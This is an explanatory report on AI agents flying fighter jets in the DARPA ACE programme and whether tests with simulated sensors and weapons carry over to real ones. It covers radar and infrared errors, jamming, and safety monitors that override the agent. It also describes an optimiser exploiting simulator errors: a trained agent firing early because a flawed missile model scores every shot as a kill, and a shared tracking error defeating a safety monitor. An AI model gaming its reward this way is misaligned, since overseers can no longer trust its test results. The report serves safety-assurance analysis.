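# AI-flown combat aircraft: whether tests with simulated sensors and weapons carry over to real ones, and what this means for safety assurance

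## What is real and what is simulated when an AI flies a fighter

In an AI-flown combat aircraft, a trained piece of software called an agent decides how the aircraft flies. The agent may also manage sensors or propose when to use a weapon. Most public knowledge of such aircraft comes from the United States, where the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has developed them with the Air Force through the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. ACE began entirely in software. At the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, teams entered agents in one-on-one dogfights inside a simulator built around a model of the F-16. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the trials from a competitor's side. In December 2022, as DARPA (2023) reported, developers loaded their agents into a real jet at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In September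 2023 an agent flew that jet against an F-16 flown by a human, and in 2026 agents began to use an operational infrared sensor and to fly standard F-16s. Since the 2020 trials, testers have replaced simulated parts of the fight with real ones a few at a time, and the mix has differed from one test to the next.

The agents have flown two types of aircraft. The X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16D, is the only one of its kind. It belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School and can imitate how many other aircraft fly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, software added in its latest rebuild lets an agent fly it, with a safety pilot on board who can take over. The VENOM aircraft (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) are six F-16s with an add-on kit that automates a standard jet's flight controls and sensors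 without changing its core software. When DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown one of them, it explained that the pilot uses a switch to give the agent control or take it back.

Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning rather than programming the manoeuvres by hand. The agent flies a simulated aircraft, a reward function adds or subtracts points according to what happens, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Shield AI is one of the companies whose agents flew the X-62A. In its case study *Autonomy for the World*, the engineer Chris Graham gives a figure of millions of simulated dogfights a day, against a league of steadily stronger opponents. No air force could fly that many, so the agent trains in simulation and learns to use whatever information the simulator supplies. If the simulator always gives it the opponent's exact position, the agent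 has no chance to learn what to do without it.

### From the target to the weapon

The chain from an enemy aircraft to a weapon aimed at it has eight parts: the target, the sensor, the signal processing, the track, the agent's input, the agent's command, the flight control system and the weapon. Testers can choose whether most of these parts are real or simulated, independently of the others.

A real target is an aircraft in the air, while a simulated one may be only a data file or a second agent flying a software aircraft. On the December 2022 flights, the X-62A manoeuvred against both a simulated adversary and "constructive AI red-team agents", according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. A real target can still be unrealistic. The F-16 in the 2023 dogfight transmitted its own position to the X-62A throughout, which an enemy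 would not do.

Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. An infrared search and track (IRST) sensor follows an aircraft by its heat and emits nothing, and a radar warning receiver picks up signals from other radars. To simulate any of these, a program takes the target's true position and computes what the sensor would have reported. More detailed programs include the sensor's errors, while simpler ones omit them. The simplest setup doesn't model the sensor at all and passes on the target's true position.

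*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the test pilot Gregory Search, lists some of the significant sensor and navigation errors that an agent would meet in service. Warning receivers report threats that are not there. Radars can mistake one range or speed for another, depending on how often they send pulses. Infrared cameras lose a target that has too little contrast with the sky. An aircraft that loses GPS falls back on inertial navigation, whose position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. A radar in the nose also covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and in a turning fight the opponent spends much of the time outside it, as The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* stresses.

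**Signal processing.** Real sensors produce many raw measurements, most of which have nothing to do with any aircraft. Onboard computers filter these into detections, discarding some true signals and keeping some false ones. A test that starts from the target's true position has nothing to filter, so it leaves out this step.

**Track.** Here lies the difference on which most of the later questions turn. The ground-truth state is the actual position, speed and attitude of every aircraft, as a simulator or a cooperative data link reports it. A track is a sensor system's running estimate of where a target is and how it moves, with errors, delays and gaps. Write the true state at time *t* as *x*(*t*) and the track as *x̂*(*t*). The error is then

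*e*(*t*) = *x̂*(*t*) − *x*(*t*).

The error *e* is always zero in a simulator that gives the AI the true state, but in real flight it depends on range, weather, the target's manoeuvres and anything the enemy does to increase it.

Delay alone can make tracking data considerably less accurate. In the 2023 tests the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, the gap shrank by 1,760 feet every second, and a position reading one tenth of a second old would be off by about 176 feet. Tracking software corrects for this by predicting the target's current position, which works well while the target flies straight but less well when it turns hard, as it does in a dogfight.

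**The agent's input.** Engineers call the set of numbers that reaches the agent its observation space. In the X-62A tests, Search wrote, the adversary aircraft sent the agent everything it needed to know about the adversary. That came to fewer than 100 parameters, whereas operational sensors could deliver megabits per second to the aircraft's computer. Ryan Hefron, who then managed ACE for DARPA, told reporters in 2024 that the team hung pods on both aircraft and used them as a data link. Each aircraft sent its state to the other, and the X-62A's computers passed the data to the agent. Hefron disputed that this amounted to piping in truth data, because the link added noise that a simulator would not have. That is fair, though noise in data the other aircraft shares willingly is a much milder problem than detecting an opponent that is trying to hide.

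An agent in an operational fighter need not take in the raw sensor data, despite its volume. Designers could put ordinary signal processing and tracking software in front of the agent, which would then receive a short list of numbers per target, much as it did on the X-62A. Search treats the amount of processing as an open and difficult design choice. Unlike on the X-62A, though, each entry in the list would be an estimate that could be stale, missing or false, and an agent trained on exact values has no built-in way to tell.

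In ACE, the agents moved the equivalent of the pilot's stick, rudder and throttle. Other designs work one level up. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper that used a simulation of the X-62A, a neural network set engine power, roll rate and load factor (how many g the aircraft pulls). An agent could also work at a still higher level and choose which target to deal with first. The command is the same string of numbers in a simulator and in a jet, but a different system receives it.

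**Flight control.** The F-16's designers made the airframe unstable so that it would be more agile, which means a computer has to steady it continuously. A pilot's stick movement is a request to that computer, and so is an agent's command. A simulation replaces the aircraft with a set of equations. The F-16 model that Search used has 13, covering forces, rotations, position and engine lag. Models of this type simplify by assuming, for example, a flat Earth and a rigid airframe. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told the same 2024 roundtable that the team found many deviations from the simulations once the agents flew for real, even with perfect data about the opponent. The X-62A is itself a real aircraft that uses software to imitate other aircraft, and in December 2022 it was imitating an F-16.

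A simulated weapon is a software model that computes where a missile or bullet would have gone if the aircraft had fired it. Engineers also call the missile version a flyout model. The accuracy of the result depends on the model's inputs. If the model receives the target's true position, a "kill" shows that the agent brought the aircraft to a good firing position, but not that the missile's seeker would have found the target or that the sensors would have supported the shot. A real launch is irreversible and also involves the release mechanism, motor, seeker and fuze.

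### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Military testers have older terms for such mixtures of real and simulated elements. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Glossary* (1998) defines a live simulation as real people operating real systems, a virtual simulation as real people operating simulated systems (such as a pilot in a flight simulator), and a constructive simulation as simulated people operating simulated systems. According to the same entry, the boundaries between these categories are blurred, and none of them covers simulated people operating real equipment, such as "smart vehicles". An F-16 flown by an AI agent belongs to this missing category.

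One test can combine all these elements, as in Have Remy, a Test Pilot School project with Lockheed Martin that flew in autumn 2025. Participants told Aerospace America that a two-person crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed go. The agent then maneuvered the real jet, sometimes hard enough to nauseate the crew, to escape a missile that existed only in software. The crew took back the controls when the missile hit or missed, or when the aircraft exceeded a safety parameter.

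The table compares four tests. The entries for HAVE HEAT, the 2026 test with a real infrared sensor, come from The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*.

| | AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | X-62A dogfight, 2023 | Have Remy, 2025 | HAVE HEAT, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft the agent flew | Simulated F-16 | Real X-62A | Real X-62A | Real X-62A |
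| Opponent or threat | Simulated F-16 | Real F-16, human pilot | Simulated missile | Real T-38 trainer |
| Agent's source of data on it | Simulator | Data link from the F-16 | Simulation | Infrared pod on the X-62A |
| Weapon | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated (the threat itself) | None reported |

Safety, availability and cost all give engineers good reasons to leave links simulated. Some of the Have Remy scenarios gave the aircraft no way to escape, so a trial that was useful with a software missile would have been unacceptable with a live missile and a crew on board. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) permits simulated threats where testers cannot get the actual ones, and simulated scenarios where scale or safety rules out a live test. Search put the cost of flight time for ACE in the millions of dollars, on top of months of planning among dozens of organisations.

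Valpiani's further reason was ordinary experimental method. If an agent with a new sensor, a new opponent and a new airframe flies badly, testers can't tell which of the three was the cause. So they hold most things fixed, give the agent near-perfect data and find out first whether it can fly the jet. But such a test provides no evidence about whatever they held fixed. DARPA acknowledges this in its description of the follow-on programme, *AIR* (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements), where it lists fully integrated sensors and deceptive effects among "previously avoided research dimensions".

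### Performance and safety can part ways

Moving an agent from simulated to real equipment raises questions about performance and safety that are easy to confuse. The performance question is whether the agent still reaches a firing position or evades a missile about as often as it did in the simulator. The safety question is whether the reasons for believing that the aircraft will not hit the ground or another aircraft still hold.

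Shield AI set separate criteria for performance and safety. For performance, an agent had to win more than 90% of the matches it began on the attack and die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. For safety, it had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Early flights showed why one set of criteria could not replace the other. The test pilots found the agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot, so the engineers had to add a limit on closing speed to its training.

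A safety argument also depends on assumptions that a score does not. Test aircraft often rely on run-time assurance, a separate and simpler system that watches the agent and overrides commands that would break a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues built a version for the X-62A, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). It needs a model of the aircraft, a backup manoeuvre and a function *h*(*x*) that stays at or above zero as long as the state *x* is safe. For an altitude floor, *x* comes from the aircraft's own instruments. For separation from another aircraft, *h* would be the distance between the two minus 1,000 feet, and the system has to be given that distance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that automatic systems that prevent mid-air collisions monitor the aircraft's state relative to others, so they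 have the same need.

Suppose an agent has learned to break off its attacks at 1,100 feet. In simulation, with true positions, it gets its shots and never breaks the 1,000-foot rule. On a real aircraft, its track of the target overstates the range by 300 feet. The agent still gets its shots, but it breaks off at a true distance of 800 feet, and a safety monitor that uses the same track computes 1,100 feet and does not intervene. The agent's performance has carried over to the real aircraft, but the safety argument no longer holds because it depended on the measured distance being the true one. Conversely, an agent that loses its track and flies straight on at a safe height, well clear of everyone, is useless in a fight even though it keeps every safety rule.

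## Theory: what changes when true positions are replaced by radar tracks and jamming

When a simulator gives an agent the ground-truth state, the agent faces what mathematicians call a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. It also has a reward function *R* and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions, and a trained agent is one such rule. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

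*V* = E[*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …]

A state is "Markov" if also knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. An agent that knows exactly where both jets are, how they are moving and which missiles are in the air does not need to remember the last ten seconds.

An agent that receives tracks faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for such problems from operations research into AI. A POMDP has everything an MDP has, plus a set of observations and a function *Z*(*o* | *s′*, *a*), the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. The agent never sees *s* itself. The most it can have is a belief *b*, a probability for every possible state, which it updates after each action and observation:

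*b′*(*s′*) = *η* *Z*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) Σₛ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts where things should be now, *Z* corrects the prediction with the new measurement, and *η* rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Tracking software on a fighter does a simplified version of this. A track is a compressed belief, usually a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

In an MDP the best action depends only on the current state, while in a POMDP it depends on the whole history of actions and observations, or on the belief that summarises them, as *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains. Treating each belief as a state turns a POMDP back into a fully observed problem, but one with infinitely many states, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) points out. A radar track updated a moment ago and one that has coasted on prediction for six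 seconds can contain the same position and speed. The two tracks require different actions, but an agent that receives only position and speed can't tell them apart.

### Why an agent trained on the truth does not look

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) gives a version of the standard illustration, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns 0, and listening reveals where the tiger is but loses 1 point. Someone who already knows where the tiger is opens the safe door without listening. A policy that copies this behavior without that knowledge averages 50 points, while one that listens first earns 99.

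Arora and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They called an action "informative" if it leads to an observation and no fully informed policy would take it. When the information from such an action adds more points than the action subtracts, planning methods built on full observability fall short by at least the difference, which is 49 points in the tiger example. In their second example, which is closer to aviation, a drone searches a grid of nine cells for a car and earns 100 points for reaching it. Climbing to look over the whole grid subtracts 2 points, and an ordinary move subtracts 1. If the car's position is given, the best policy is to fly straight there, so a planner that assumes full information never includes a climb in its plan, even when climbing would help find the car.

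For a fighter, the corresponding action is to fly so that the opponent stays inside the radar's cone. This often means giving up some position or energy, and it gains nothing in a simulator that supplies true positions. Suppose an agent has learned a manoeuvre that puts a target flying at 300 metres per second outside the cone for six seconds. If the target starts a 5 g turn as it leaves the cone, it ends up nearly 900 metres from its predicted position, and the radar may have to search for it again, a risk that the agent's training score did not reflect.

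In a gun attack, an agent trained on true positions would keep its radar on the target by accident, because the nose has to point roughly at the opponent anyway. Arora and colleagues accept that methods assuming full information work quite well where the rewarding actions also supply the information. In defence and at long range, the actions that earn reward can differ from those that supply information. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a long-range task in which an aircraft may have to support a missile it has launched while evading one coming towards it. Good results in close dogfights are therefore weak evidence about beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat.

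Developers can use a truth-trained agent as a teacher and fly a second agent that learns to copy it using only sensor data. But Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, showed that copying can fail even when the student has no way to gather information. In their variant of the tiger problem, the left door earns 2 when it is the correct choice, and the right door earns 1 when it is. The teacher always picks correctly, choosing each door half the time. The student can't see which door is correct, so it learns to pick at random and averages 0.75, although always opening the left door would earn an average of 1. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives a similar formal counterexample in which the observations carry some information about the state. To avoid this failure, Li and colleagues train teacher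 and student together and restrict the teacher to behaviour the student can imitate. True positions can therefore still be useful in training, provided the policy that flies has learned to act without them.

Training on the right problem doesn't guarantee success either. *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022) had agents play old video games while seeing only part of the screen through a window they could move. After ten million training steps, they performed much worse than with the full screen, and in two games they did no better than random play. In one of the two, a shooting game, an agent that kept the window on its own ship could see the bullets but not the ships firing them.

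*Stone Soup Multi-Target Tracking Feature Extraction For Autonomous Search And Track* (Ewers, Gibbs and Anderson, 2025) reports better results with a simulated radar whose field of view was only 9 degrees wide. Agents that chose where to point the radar outperformed simple search-and-track rules. They received seven numbers for each target: range, two angles, three components of velocity and a measure of the track's uncertainty. The uncertainty measure lets an agent treat a stale track differently from a fresh one. However, the radar stood still and could turn instantly without penalty. On a fighter, pointing the sensor and flying the aircraft are partly the same decision, and the simulation leaves out the conflict between them.

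### How a measured position goes wrong

A radar has to detect a target, say one 50 km away and closing at 300 metres per second, before it can measure anything about it. The receiver does this by comparing each return with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from noise but causes the radar to miss more real aircraft. *Detection Theory*, a US Air Force Academy lesson, gives a common operating point of 90% detection with a one-in-a-million false-alarm probability. Reaching it takes a signal about 20 times as strong as the noise (13 decibels) for a steady target, and around 21 decibels for a target whose echo fades from one scan to the next. Detection range varies inversely with the fourth root of the required signal, so a radar that meets this standard at 80 km against the steady target meets it only at about 50 km against the fading one.

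With a false-alarm probability of one in a million per test, a radar that tests 100,000 combinations of direction, range and speed ten times a second would produce one false alarm per second on average. The rate depends heavily on how accurately the radar estimates its own noise level. By the formula in Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection*, if the noise is twice the estimate, the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Radars therefore keep re-estimating the noise. Misses also cluster, because an aircraft that has turned a weakly reflecting side towards the radar stays hard to see until it turns again. If each look has a 10% chance of a miss, three misses in a row are therefore more likely than the one in a thousand expected from independent looks.

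**Angle error.** A radar whose direction measurement is off by 5 milliradians (about 0.3 degrees) misplaces a target 50 km away by 250 metres sideways, and one 5 km away by 25 metres. Simulators often add such errors as random noise, but part of the real error depends on what the aircraft itself is doing. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) describes this effect for interceptors. The radome, the cover over the antenna, bends the incoming signal by an amount that depends on where the signal passes through it. When the interceptor rotates, the bending changes and the target seems to move. The guidance system responds to this false motion, which causes more rotation. With no bending by the radome, no aerodynamic uncertainty and no evasion by the target, the three flight control systems in the study performed essentially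 alike, so a test under those conditions could not have shown which of them would cope with a real radome.

A 2-second delay puts the reported position 600 metres behind a target moving at 300 metres per second. For the approaching target, this error lies along the line of sight and the angle error lies across it, so the combined error is about 650 metres. If the target were in a 5 g turn, about 100 metres of the delay error would remain even after the tracker's prediction.

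**Range and velocity ambiguity.** A radar measures range by timing an echo. If the echo returns after the next pulse has gone out, the radar can't match it to the pulse that produced it. The longest range it can measure unambiguously is *c*/(2 × PRF), where *c* is the speed of light and PRF is the number of pulses per second. At 10,000 pulses per second this is 15 km, so our target at 50 km would appear at 50 − 3 × 15 = 5 km.

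Speed has a similar limit, because the radar measures it from a frequency shift that it samples once per pulse. For a common fighter-radar wavelength of 3 cm, the limit at the same pulse rate is 75 metres per second in either direction. A closing speed of 300 metres per second would wrap around to zero, so the radar would report a target 5 km away that isn't getting any closer. Raising the pulse rate raises the limit on speed but lowers the limit on range. USAFA's *Pulse Radars & Ambiguity* shows that the product of the two limits depends only on the wavelength, so no single pulse rate makes both large. Real radars therefore use several pulse rates and look for the one range and speed consistent with all of them. This usually works, but when it fails, the range error is 15 km or a multiple of it, compared with the few hundred metres that random noise produces.

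An infrared search and track (IRST) sensor measures direction well but doesn't measure range directly, so a slow aircraft nearby and a fast one far away can trace the same line across the sky. When a low-contrast sky causes the sensor to lose an aircraft, the gap lasts as long as that background does. A simulator that deletes one frame in ten at random will therefore contain very few of the long gaps that matter.

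**False radar warnings.** The rarer real threats are, the larger the share of warnings that are false. Suppose an enemy radar is guiding a missile at the aircraft in 1% of all ten-second periods. The warning receiver reports 95% of these and gives a false warning in 5% of the other periods. Then only about 16% of the warnings are genuine. An agent trained in a simulator where every warning is true will learn to break off its attack each time. In service, it would abandon about five attacks because of false warnings for every missile it evaded.

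An inertial navigation system that drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour has a position error of about 740 metres after thirty minutes without GPS. This error has little effect on the aircraft's own radar measurements, which are relative to the aircraft. It matters when a wingman sends a target's position in map coordinates, or when the agent must stay on one side of a line on the map.

**Wrong association.** Radar returns don't show which aircraft they came from, so the tracker has to work it out. Seen from 50 km, two aircraft 200 metres apart are separated by 4 milliradians, less than the angle error above. The tracker may merge them into one track, or swap their tracks when they cross. The agent would then chase the wrong aircraft while the track still looked normal. Ewers and colleagues note that earlier work on learning agents for radar avoided the problem by assuming a known number of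 widely separated targets.

**Wrong identification.** A track can misidentify an aircraft even when its position is exact and the error *e* is zero. The consequences can be worse than those of any distance error. Open simulators tend to give the agent information that a real aircraft would have to infer from its sensors. In Sun and Tan's BVR simulator, the agent receives 40 numbers for each aircraft or missile, including which team it is on. *BVR Gym* (2024), another open environment, acknowledges that sensors have limited range and precision and are sensitive to countermeasures, but its listed input to the agent includes the opponent's speed and altitude.

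The typical error may be a few hundred metres, but tracks may occasionally jump many kilometres, have long gaps or show aircraft that don't exist. Adding small bell-curve errors to the true positions doesn't reproduce many of these failures, so an agent can perform well in such tests without having encountered the errors that would defeat it.

### Errors that an opponent chooses

Everything so far comes from physics and imperfect equipment. Such errors may be large, but they don't depend on what would hurt the agent most. Electronic warfare (EW) differs because a person or a machine on the other side picks the error with a purpose. Write *J*(*π*, *e*) for how well policy *π* does when the sensors' errors follow the pattern *e*. A test with random errors estimates an average over a probability distribution *p*:

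E*ₑ*∼*ₚ*[*J*(*π*, *e*)]

An opponent who can produce any pattern in some set *E* looks instead for the pattern *e* that minimizes *J*(*π*, *e*). That minimum can't be higher than the average over the same patterns, and it can be lower by as much as the full range of *J*.

Suppose an agent wins 990 of 1,000 simulated fights with random sensor errors, and all ten losses come from one pattern of errors that occurs by chance once in a hundred fights. An opponent who can create that pattern at will wins every time. Running 100,000 fights instead of 1,000 would give a more precise estimate of how often the pattern occurs by chance, but the agent would still lose every fight against that opponent.

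Errors also stop being independent when an opponent causes them. If the 250-metre angle error were random and independent at each look, averaging 25 looks would cut it to 50 metres, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of looks. An error that an opponent holds steady is still 250 metres after 25 looks or 2,500. Adding a second sensor runs into the same problem. If radar and infrared each fail a tenth of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail once in a hundred times. But an opponent who can affect both will try to make them fail together at the worst moment, so multiplying failure rates measured in peacetime would badly understate the risk.

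Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, studied a simple form of the problem. An adversary picks one of *n* possible environments before the start, the agent doesn't know which, and a policy's value is its result in the worst one. They warn that optimising an average over candidate models can hide poor behaviour in one of them. They also show that although a single known POMDP always has an optimal policy without randomness, an agent may need to randomise its actions to get the best worst-case result when an adversary chooses the environment. A repeatable agent is easier to test, but an opponent who has watched it can prepare for what it will do.

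In the model of Brice and colleagues, the adversary chooses only once, but an electronic warfare operator can react to the agent throughout the fight, which makes the problem a game with hidden information. The researchers described the exact difficulty of this game as an open question. Even their simpler problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it, so no one is going to compute the optimal answer for a realistic air battle.

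An agent need not be safe against every conceivable error. An opponent who could write any number into the track would defeat any agent and any human pilot, but real opponents have limited power, time and knowledge of their target. Requiring a guarantee that ignores those limits would rule out every aircraft ever built. A claim that an agent tolerates jamming is therefore meaningful only if it states the set *E* of errors the opponent is assumed to be able to cause. That assumption rests on intelligence and measurements, both of which go out of date. Search draws a related conclusion from the pace at which sensors and their software change. He calls a rigid attempt to replicate detection performance accurately "a losing strategy" and proposes a simulator that users can alter in days. This helps developers keep up with what they know about the opponent, but it doesn't give them information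 they lack.

### How far a simulator's score can be trusted

Reinforcement learning has a standard theorem on the gap between a model and reality. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and researchers call it the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows. Take a real MDP and a simulated one with the same states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. In every state, let the simulated reward differ from the real one by at most *ε*ᵣ. Let the probabilities of the next state differ by at most *ε*ₜ, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then for any policy, the values in the two differ by no more than

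|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *ε*ᵣ/(1 − *γ*) + *γε*ₜ/(2(1 − *γ*)²)

Now put in numbers. With *γ* = 0.99, rewards up to about 100 steps ahead count substantially, and the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Let the simulated rewards be exactly right and let *ε*ₜ be 0.02, which means that 1% of the probability is in the wrong place at each step. Few people would complain about such a simulator. The bound is

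0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99

An agent that scores a perfect 100 in the simulator might therefore score anywhere from 1 to 100 in reality, a range too wide to be of any use for certification.

Part of the trouble is a crude proof, which lets errors pile up beyond 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr tracked instead how much the real and simulated futures still overlap after each step, and obtained a bound that no one can improve without further assumptions:

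|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ 1/(1 − *γ*) − (1 − *ε*ᵣ)/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*ₜ/2))

With the same numbers, the improved bound is about 50 out of 100, which is still useless for certifying anything. It falls to 5 out of 100 only if the simulator misplaces no more than about one part in 1,900 of the probability at each step. The bound is looser for longer engagements. With *γ* = 0.999 and the original 1% error, it is about 909 out of 1,000.

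Lobel and Parr use an ordinary example to prove that their bound is exact. One model stays in a good state forever, while the other has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad state and never leaving. In air combat, the first model could be a simulator that omits a small chance of losing the target for good. With a 1% chance per step, the agent would still have the target after 100 steps only about 37% of the time. The bound is loose for most pairs of models, but it is exact for a single missing failure of this kind, which a sensor simulation is likely to leave out.

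The lemma also requires the error to stay below *ε*ₜ in every state and for every action. Nobody has a value for this maximum, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it is hard to assess in practice. In a POMDP the comparison would have to cover the sensors' errors as well as the aircraft's motion, and with a jammer present the "real" model changes whenever the opponent does. The true gap may well be small, but the lemma can't establish that, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

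### What an optimiser does with a wrong simulator

The simulation lemma compares the same policy in two models, however that policy was found. Training makes the comparison harsher because it searches a vast number of policies for the one with the highest simulated score, which is the real score plus the simulator's error. A policy can therefore score highest because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it.

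If 1,000 tactics would all score 50 in reality, and a simulator's error for each tactic is random with a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking tactic will score about 66 in the simulator on average. All 16 extra points are error. Training that runs millions of simulated dogfights a day has far more opportunity to find such errors than any human tester. A policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by at most twice Lobel and Parr's bound. In the example with a 1% error, that limit is 99.5 points out of 100.

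This can easily happen with weapon models, because the reward for a kill is large and no real weapon is fired that could reveal the model's errors. In one comparison, Sun and Tan fired a simulated AIM-120 missile from 16.21 nautical miles at an F-16 flying straight. Changing only the missile's steering rule cut the time to impact from 36 seconds to 28 and raised the impact speed from Mach 1.35 to Mach 1.71. They present this as a sanity check, not as validation of a real weapon. But a jet at 300 metres per second flies 2.4 km in those 8 seconds. An agent trained against the slower missile could learn an escape that works in the simulator but starts too late in real flight. When attacking, an agent trained with a missile model whose seeker always finds its target would learn to fire early and turn away, because every such shot would count as a kill.

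Machine-learned models add another layer of approximation. *PoKER* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate an air-to-air missile's probability of a kill. Under its AIR programme, DARPA wants agents for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. *Lockheed Lands $4.6M AI DARPA Contract* describes work for the programme on AI surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons, and BAE Systems' *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* announced a similar use of machine learning. A surrogate can replace a slower, more detailed simulation, so the agent gets more practice. However, it is most accurate near the data it was trained on, and optimisation may lead the agent away from that data.

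*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that makes this explicit. One term of its bound is the model's error on the data, and the other grows with the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. A sensor model built from missions flown by human pilots may therefore be excellent for the way humans fly and poor for an agent that flies differently. Some researchers limit the resulting error by running the policy in a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. At Sun and Tan's interval of 0.4 seconds per decision, that is less than 4 seconds, a fraction of one missile's flight. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator, since the bound itself can't be tightened.

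Checking a simulator at typical flight conditions is therefore not enough. It most needs checking at the conditions the trained agent steers toward, which nobody knows until after training and which can change each time the agent is retrained on a corrected simulator. Domain randomization, which trains an agent across many varied simulations, makes it harder for the agent to exploit an error that only some of them contain. It does not help with an error they all share. If the missile's seeker finds the target in every simulation, the agent will not learn that a seeker can fail, however much the missile's speed and drag vary.

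## Controlled experiments on transfer from simulation to reality

Developers of fighter agents publish few numbers, so outsiders can seldom check how well an agent carried over from simulation. Researchers who work with small drones, open simulators and public radar images publish far more, including some of their failures. Their results show how well the usual remedies for an inaccurate simulator work.

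### How developers try to close the gap

Domain randomization starts from a simulator with adjustable settings *ξ*, such as the aircraft's weight, the wind and the noise in its sensors. For each practice run, the training program draws new settings from a distribution *p*. Training then looks for the policy *π* with the highest average score,

E[*J*(*π*, *ξ*)], with *ξ* drawn from *p*,

where *J* again measures how well the policy does, here under settings *ξ*. The agent doesn't know which settings it will meet, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the range. The Have Remy team used this method too.

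Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, adapted domain randomization to radar images. They describe the aim as stretching the training data until they cover the real data, and call this a heuristic, since nothing in the formula guarantees it. If the real settings lie outside *p*, the distribution of simulated settings, the agent never trains on them. Settings that lie inside *p* but come up rarely have little effect on the average score that training maximizes. For example, a policy that scores 90 in 99% of the simulations and 0 in the rest averages 89.1, so training selects it over one that scores 88 everywhere, even though the first policy would fail if reality resembled the other 1%.

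Developers can also fit the simulator to flight data. They fly the aircraft, record its motion and control positions, and choose the coefficients that best reproduce the recorded forces. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used flight data to find the throttle setting at which their drone hovers. They also rebuilt its real autopilot's logic and settings in the simulator.

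Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, fitted a model of a 2.9-kilogram winged drone using data from three flights. The model includes the lift slope, which is how fast lift grows as the wing tilts up into the airflow. The first flight, which relied on the autopilot's estimate of the wing's angle to the air, gave a lift slope of 1.34. The next two, which measured the angle with a wind vane, gave 3.11 and 2.85. The team settled on 2.90. If they had stopped after the first flight and randomly varied the lift slope in simulation by up to 30% around 1.34, the range would have ended at about 1.75, and every simulated aircraft would have had far too little lift. Randomization therefore still depends on measurements accurate enough to put the range in roughly the right place.

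In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer feeds simulated inputs to real equipment. Engineers often run these tests on a bench, but van Hamersveld and colleagues ran theirs in flight. Such a test covers the real equipment that comes after the point where the simulated signal enters, but nothing before it.

### A drone interceptor and its virtual targets

Van Hamersveld and colleagues wanted a cheap drone that could chase down strike drones using a single camera. Onboard software draws a box around the target in each image, and a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, turns the boxes into a track. The filter estimates range from the size of the box, assuming the target has a 1.7-metre wingspan. A neural network receives the track and the interceptor's own motion, along with the filter's uncertainty and the time since the last detection, which allow it to distinguish a current track from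 an outdated one. The network moves the throttle and control surfaces directly.

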